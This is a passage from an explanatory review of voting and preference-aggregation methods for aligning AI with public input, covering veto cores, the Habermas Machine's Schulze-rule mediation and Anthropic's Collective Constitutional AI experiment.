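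Loreggia's rule combines all of one person's texts, which stops simple repetition, but it still gives more influence to people who mention more items. Suppose the list also includes six minor candidates whom nobody has mentioned. If one of the ten people who like only Bob added that she likes all six as well, though less than Bob, he would get 14 points from her instead of two and beat Ann by 52 to 50, even if everything she wrote was true. This cannot happen in an ordinary Borda count, because every complete ballot gives out the same points.

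Exaggerated praise has no effect on a polarity count, since "superb" and "good" both count as one positive opinion. But people can gain by withholding praise. If 11 of the 20 people who like both candidates stopped praising Bob, Ann would win 20 to 19. Mohsin and colleagues' fractional votes bring back the advantage of strong wording, because a bigger difference in sentiment can give the writer's favourite a larger share of her vote.

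Grandi considers individual misreporting uninteresting in this setting because people who post online have no incentive to misstate their opinions. He expects fake accounts and bribery to be more common. His assumption about incentives is reasonable for opinions people wrote for other reasons, but once a developer announces that written feedback will shape the assistant, people do have an incentive to misreport.

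| Method | What it needs | What it keeps | What it loses | A way to gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting positive texts | A polarity for each text | Acceptability | Comparisons, equal weight per person | Post more often |
| Borda count for sentiment | Polarities and comparisons, grouped by writer | Acceptability, some comparisons | Equal weight per person | Praise minor options as well |
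| Mohsin and colleagues' fractional votes | Texts and labelled examples | Predicted comparisons, some intensity | Acceptability, equal weight per person | Write more emphatically |
| Approval ballots | One set of acceptable options per person | Acceptability, equal weight | Comparisons between acceptable options | Stop approving a rival |
| Ranked ballots | One ranking per person | Comparisons, equal weight | Acceptability, intensity | Move a rival down |

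### Ballots with a line of acceptability

A ballot can record both a voter's ranking and the point at which options stop being acceptable, so nobody has to guess either from a text. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) use such ballots to find the set of options that have society's consent. Each voter gives every option a utility and marks as acceptable those above her own threshold. The resulting set may contain every option or none, and someone else later chooses among any that remain.

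They consider three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A simple threshold, such as acceptance by half the voters, deals only with the first.

To protect minorities, they propose the disapproval veto core. A group of s people out of n can block an option if none of them accepts it and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it. A small group can therefore block only options near the bottom of all its members' rankings. In the painkiller example, a group whose members all rank an answer last needs at least nine of the 25 people to block it.

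This rule can pass an option that hardly anyone accepts if its opponents disagree about what would be better. The approval-weighted veto core compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the option, not the whole population. A group of *s* people can block an option that *a* people accept if the group prefers more than a share 1 − *s*/*a* of the options to it. Every option that passes has the support of at least half the voters. A minority of 10 percent can block about 11 percent of the options, close to its share of the population, but a minority of 40 percent can block about 67 percent.

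Dong and colleagues adapt majority comparisons to find clearly better options. A person counts in favour of one option over another if she accepts only the first, or if she accepts neither but prefers the first. The disapproval Smith set contains the options that can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. If some options are acceptable to everyone, the set contains only those.

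The rules give the following results for the painkiller answers if each person accepts her top two.

| Rule | Answers with consent |
|---|---|
| Accepted by at least half | A and C |
| Disapproval veto core | A and C |
| Approval-weighted veto core | C |
| Disapproval Smith set | C |

Under the approval-weighted veto core, the seven people who rank A last can block it, although the other 18 accept it. The disapproval Smith set excludes A because, of the people who accept only one of A and C, seven accept C and five accept A. Thirteen people prefer A to C, but eight of them accept both and so do not count in this comparison. Both rules exclude A, the Condorcet winner. That is defensible if the aim is to find answers that few people object to, but it would surprise anyone who expected the majority's favourite to pass.

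The vetoes also depend on which options are on the list. If the developer adds B′, the slightly worse copy of B, the same seven people prefer three of the four options to A. They can then block A even under the ordinary disapproval veto core, although nobody has changed their mind about A.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which annotators ranked four AI-generated responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any response as unacceptable. In 52 of these cases, the disapproval veto core approved a response that fewer than half the annotators accepted. In 50 cases, the majority threshold approved a response that a minority could have blocked under the veto core. The approval-weighted veto core avoided both failures, as the theorems guarantee, so the experiments mainly show how often the simpler rules fail.

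In 175 of the 319 cases, everyone accepted at least one response. In at least 132 of those cases, the majority threshold and both veto cores also let through responses that somebody had rejected. Applying the disapproval Smith set to the results of the approval-weighted veto core removes these rejected responses. However, flagging was optional, so some of the apparent unanimity may only mean that nobody bothered to object. Some annotators also flagged a response they had ranked above one they accepted, which the model does not allow, so Dong and colleagues had to adapt their rules to handle such ballots.

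They assume that voters are truthful and leave strategic voting to later work. In the painkiller example, two of the eight people who rank the answers A, C, B could falsely put C last and call it unacceptable. Together with the five people who honestly rank C last, they could then block it under the approval-weighted veto core, and no answer would have consent. The developer would still have to decide how the assistant responds when someone asks about the dose, and people might have wanted to vote even on a refusal.

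## Rounds of written statements and votes

The 25 people in the painkiller example choose among three answers written by someone else. If they could also propose their own, one of them might suggest a full answer with warnings that ends by asking who will take the drug. Supporters of both A and C might prefer it to all three. Two research projects have let real people shape the options as well as vote on them. One used written opinions, votes and critiques to find a statement that a group could endorse, and the other turned a public vote into principles for training a language model.

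### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that mediates between people who disagree about politics. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system looks for common ground, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation but may not hold as deep personal beliefs.

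In a typical session, five people in the UK spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to each other directly. Each question went through these steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how she would rank the 16 candidates.
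4. The Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings and picks one candidate. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The language model uses the critiques to write new candidates, which go through the same two votes.
8. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

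Every round therefore has two elections. The first uses predicted ballots, like those of the proxy agents discussed earlier, to choose among 16 candidates. In the second, people vote on four candidates, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026).

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, as in ordinary RLHF, but scores each statement separately for each person. This preserves disagreement until the vote and means the developers have to choose a voting rule openly.

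### The Schulze rule

The Schulze rule extends head-to-head voting to profiles with majority cycles by comparing chains of victories. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a chain from A to C, and its strength is the margin of its narrowest victory. One option defeats another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than any chain in the other direction. The winner is an option that no other option defeats in this sense.

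Suppose nine people rank statements A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by five votes, B beats C by three, and C beats A by one. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of three, and the direct chain from C to A has a strength of one, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B and therefore wins, although five of the nine people prefer C to A.

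A Condorcet winner always wins under the Schulze rule, because any chain of victories leading to it would have to end with a victory over it, and no option beats it. In the painkiller example, the rule picks A.

Tessler and colleagues chose the rule because very similar statements do not split the vote under it. Several of the 16 candidate statements may differ only in wording, and such near-copies can change the winner under plurality or the Borda count.

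### What happened when people revised

The experiments and the data collection for training involved 5,734 people in all. The main comparisons gave the following results.

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI statement or human mediator's statement | 439 in 75 groups | People preferred the AI statement 56% of the time |
| Revised winner or first winner | 1,692 in 349 groups | People preferred the revised one 64–68% of the time |
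| Revision with or without the critiques | 245 in 50 groups | People ranked statements that used the critiques higher |
| Reading each other's opinions without mediation | 372 in 75 groups | Agreement did not change |

The AI's lead over human mediators is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. In each group, the researchers trained one randomly chosen participant to mediate and promised that person a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The AI statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. After adjusting for length, Tessler and colleagues still found that people agreed more with the AI statements.

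The third comparison is the best evidence that revision itself helped. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the new statements, and those did better. This makes it less likely that people preferred revised statements simply because they had put more work into them or saw them last.

People's views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect. In an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the mediation process may matter more than who writes the statement.

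These people voted on new options in each round, unlike voters making best responses, and some changed their minds. Participants reported that their view had moved towards the group's in 30 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60 percent. Simulated voters with fixed preferences cannot show such changes. These shifts also complicate Condorcet efficiency, because the Condorcet winner may differ before and after the discussion, and a developer has to decide which set of preferences to use.

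The trials provide much less evidence about strategic voting, because no policy depended on the results. Someone with a stake in the outcome could exaggerate her critique to try to move the revised statement toward her view. None of the seven evaluation experiments tested this.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a sample of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Agreement rose, as it had in the other groups. There was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent.

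Views may have changed because people found the same arguments persuasive, or because the language model's statements favoured one side. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the change in its views. That makes bias in the statements a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since every group used the same model. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

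### How minorities fared

The group disagreed at the start of about 77 percent of rounds in the main experiments. The majority then grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent, so opinion moved more often towards the majority.

The revised group statements gave minority opinions more weight than the first ones did. Tessler and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, measured where it lay between "agree" and "disagree", and then estimated how much each group statement drew on minority and majority opinions. Minorities averaged 29 percent of a group, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. The measure is rough, since a text's position accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in its writer's own rating. Independent judges saw no difference between AI and human statements in whether they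 included the minority's view.

Chooi and colleagues object that these figures are averages and guarantee nothing to any particular minority. If three people in a group of five put the same statement first, the Schulze rule picks it, even if the other two rank it last of the 16.

They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It uses the same threshold as the disapproval veto core but also lets people block options they find acceptable. With five people and 16 candidate statements, each person can block their three least favourite alone, and two people can block any statement if there are ten others they both prefer. One way to find a statement nobody can block is for each person in turn to strike out three, which leaves one.

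For a large population, Chooi and colleagues use samples. A language model writes a set of statements, and the system repeatedly picks a random person, who removes the statement she likes least, until one remains. They prove that, with high probability, no group T out of n people can block the result, if blocking it requires a set S of statements that everyone in T prefers and that satisfies

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε,

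where μ(S) is the probability that the language model writes a statement in S, and ε is a small allowance for sampling error. The number of statements needed depends on ε but not on the size of the population.

For ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula in their proof still requires about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to find the worst of them. They prove that every method needs a number of statements that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε². In practice, a developer would have to predict people's rankings, so the guarantee would apply to the predictions, which may be wrong.

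Much smaller samples worked in simulations. A language model simulated 100 people with different backgrounds, and each voting rule used 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. The table shows the average ε needed so that no group in the full population can block the winner, so lower is better.

| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Borda count | 0.008 | 0.001 |
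| Schulze | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| STV | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Plurality | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.008 |

The veto rule predictably led, because the test measures what the rule was designed to achieve. The Schulze rule also came close, falling short by about one percentage point even on abortion. The critique is therefore stronger evidence that the Habermas Machine doesn't guarantee protection for minorities than that it usually ignores them. But the test used a simulated population of 100 people, so the figures do not show how often the Schulze rule fails a real group of five.

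The two rules also treat duplicate statements differently. Suppose a language model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze rule picks the insult, because the 99 copies count no more than one would. Under the veto rule, even a small minority can block the insult, because the neutral statements make up 99 percent of the options.

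However, this gives power to whoever trains the language model. If the population is split evenly between two statements, the veto rule can favour whichever one the model writes more often. Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. A developer also has to choose how much to protect minorities. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a rule by Kızılkaya and Kempe that controls this with a setting, k. An option is harder to block if more voters rank it among their top k. When k covers the whole list, the rule picks from the proportional veto core. Smaller values can give majorities more power.

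Defenders of the Habermas Machine could accept the critique and replace the Schulze rule. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, published about two months before the critique, noted that a different rule could amplify minority voices. It also suggests including more people by grouping them in layers. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then combine the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combine the clusters. This layering could make the minority problem worse. If a simple majority prevailed at every level, 216 residents (6 × 6 × 6) could determine the result, provided they sat at the right tables.

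A more basic objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can report several views, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a good defence of a statement that describes a disagreement, but it doesn't help a company that has to choose one answer about painkillers.

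### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used the results of a public vote to train a model. Anthropic collaborated on the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology. They recruited 1,002 American adults and told them their answers would become rules for an AI chatbot.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation left 275 statements, so a typical participant voted on about one in eight of them.

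Polis sorted people into two opinion groups according to their votes. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models. This made the cutoff score about 0.723.

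*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the multiplication can let a minority block a popular statement. The groups had 708 and 386 members. If everyone in the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would fail with a score of 0.70, even though 89 percent of all voters supported it.

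But the protection depends on how the software groups people. If everyone had voted on every statement, 107 people all in the smaller group could have blocked one, but 197 would have been needed if all were in the larger group. Chooi and colleagues make a related criticism: such scores protect only the groups that the software identifies, whereas a veto core protects any group that is large enough.

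Voters had little conflict on most statements. On the median statement, one side led by about 75 percentage points. This may mean that Americans largely agree about how chatbots should behave, or that the statements were too broad to reveal disagreements that would appear in particular cases.

### From statements to a trained model

The researchers reworded each successful statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model then used these instructions to compare pairs of responses, and its choices helped train the final model. The public chose the principles, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left it to the model to weigh principles that conflict.

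Researchers trained one model on the Public constitution and another on Anthropic's Standard constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The Public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
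| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The clearest difference was in social bias. The Public model showed less than the Standard model on all nine dimensions of the BBQ test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The Public model's answers to opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, which the researchers attribute to more frequent refusals. But when they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

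The gap in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and a lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The direction of the gap is also uncertain, because the measure is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table.

These results show that changing the constitution can change a model's behaviour, but not that the Public model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to tell how much the differences would vary if they repeated the training.

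### What the organisers decided

The researchers made many decisions between the vote and the training. They removed statements that they considered hateful, irrelevant or impossible to implement through a constitution, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. They also merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea would not gain influence just because several people had submitted it. To handle this problem of copies, they relied on three researchers' judgment rather than a measure of similarity. The merged versions contained wording that nobody had voted on.

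The researchers also chose to cut the list off at 95 ideas, because they wanted the new constitution to be similar in length to the old one so that their training method would work. They acknowledge that there was no "true" threshold. A shorter list would have excluded statements that passed. They could also have kept every statement and given the more popular ones more weight in training.

The researchers' decisions about whom to invite may have mattered even more. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but the recruitment company's tools could not balance it by race. The researchers also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Excluding them probably made the statements more useful, but it left out people AI systems may still affect.

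*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies representative panels to ordinary RLHF. The method chooses annotators by lottery, with quotas for demographic groups, or reweights existing annotators. The paper notes that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A panel could match the population on age and income but still contain too few parents of small children, who may have the strongest views about painkiller warnings.

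Bachmann and colleagues want the public involved at many stages of development, but in Huang and colleagues' experiment the public influenced only the constitution. Huang's team used the same prompts, training method and human feedback on helpfulness for both models.

OpenAI also funded similar work through its Democratic Inputs programme, which paid ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found that it rested on several shared but largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the programme's experiments ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in who took part, and difficulty combining views on polarising issues.

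There is less evidence about whether public input has changed the AI systems people use. Huang and colleagues compared two experimental models and included a released product, Claude Instant 1.2, mainly for reference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* remarks that efforts to make alignment more democratic do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". This is a passing comment in a survey of another field, and it would still be true if a company had used only a few principles from such an exercise. To show that the public had any influence, a company would have to publish what people asked for, what it changed in the deployed model as a result, and which requests it rejected.
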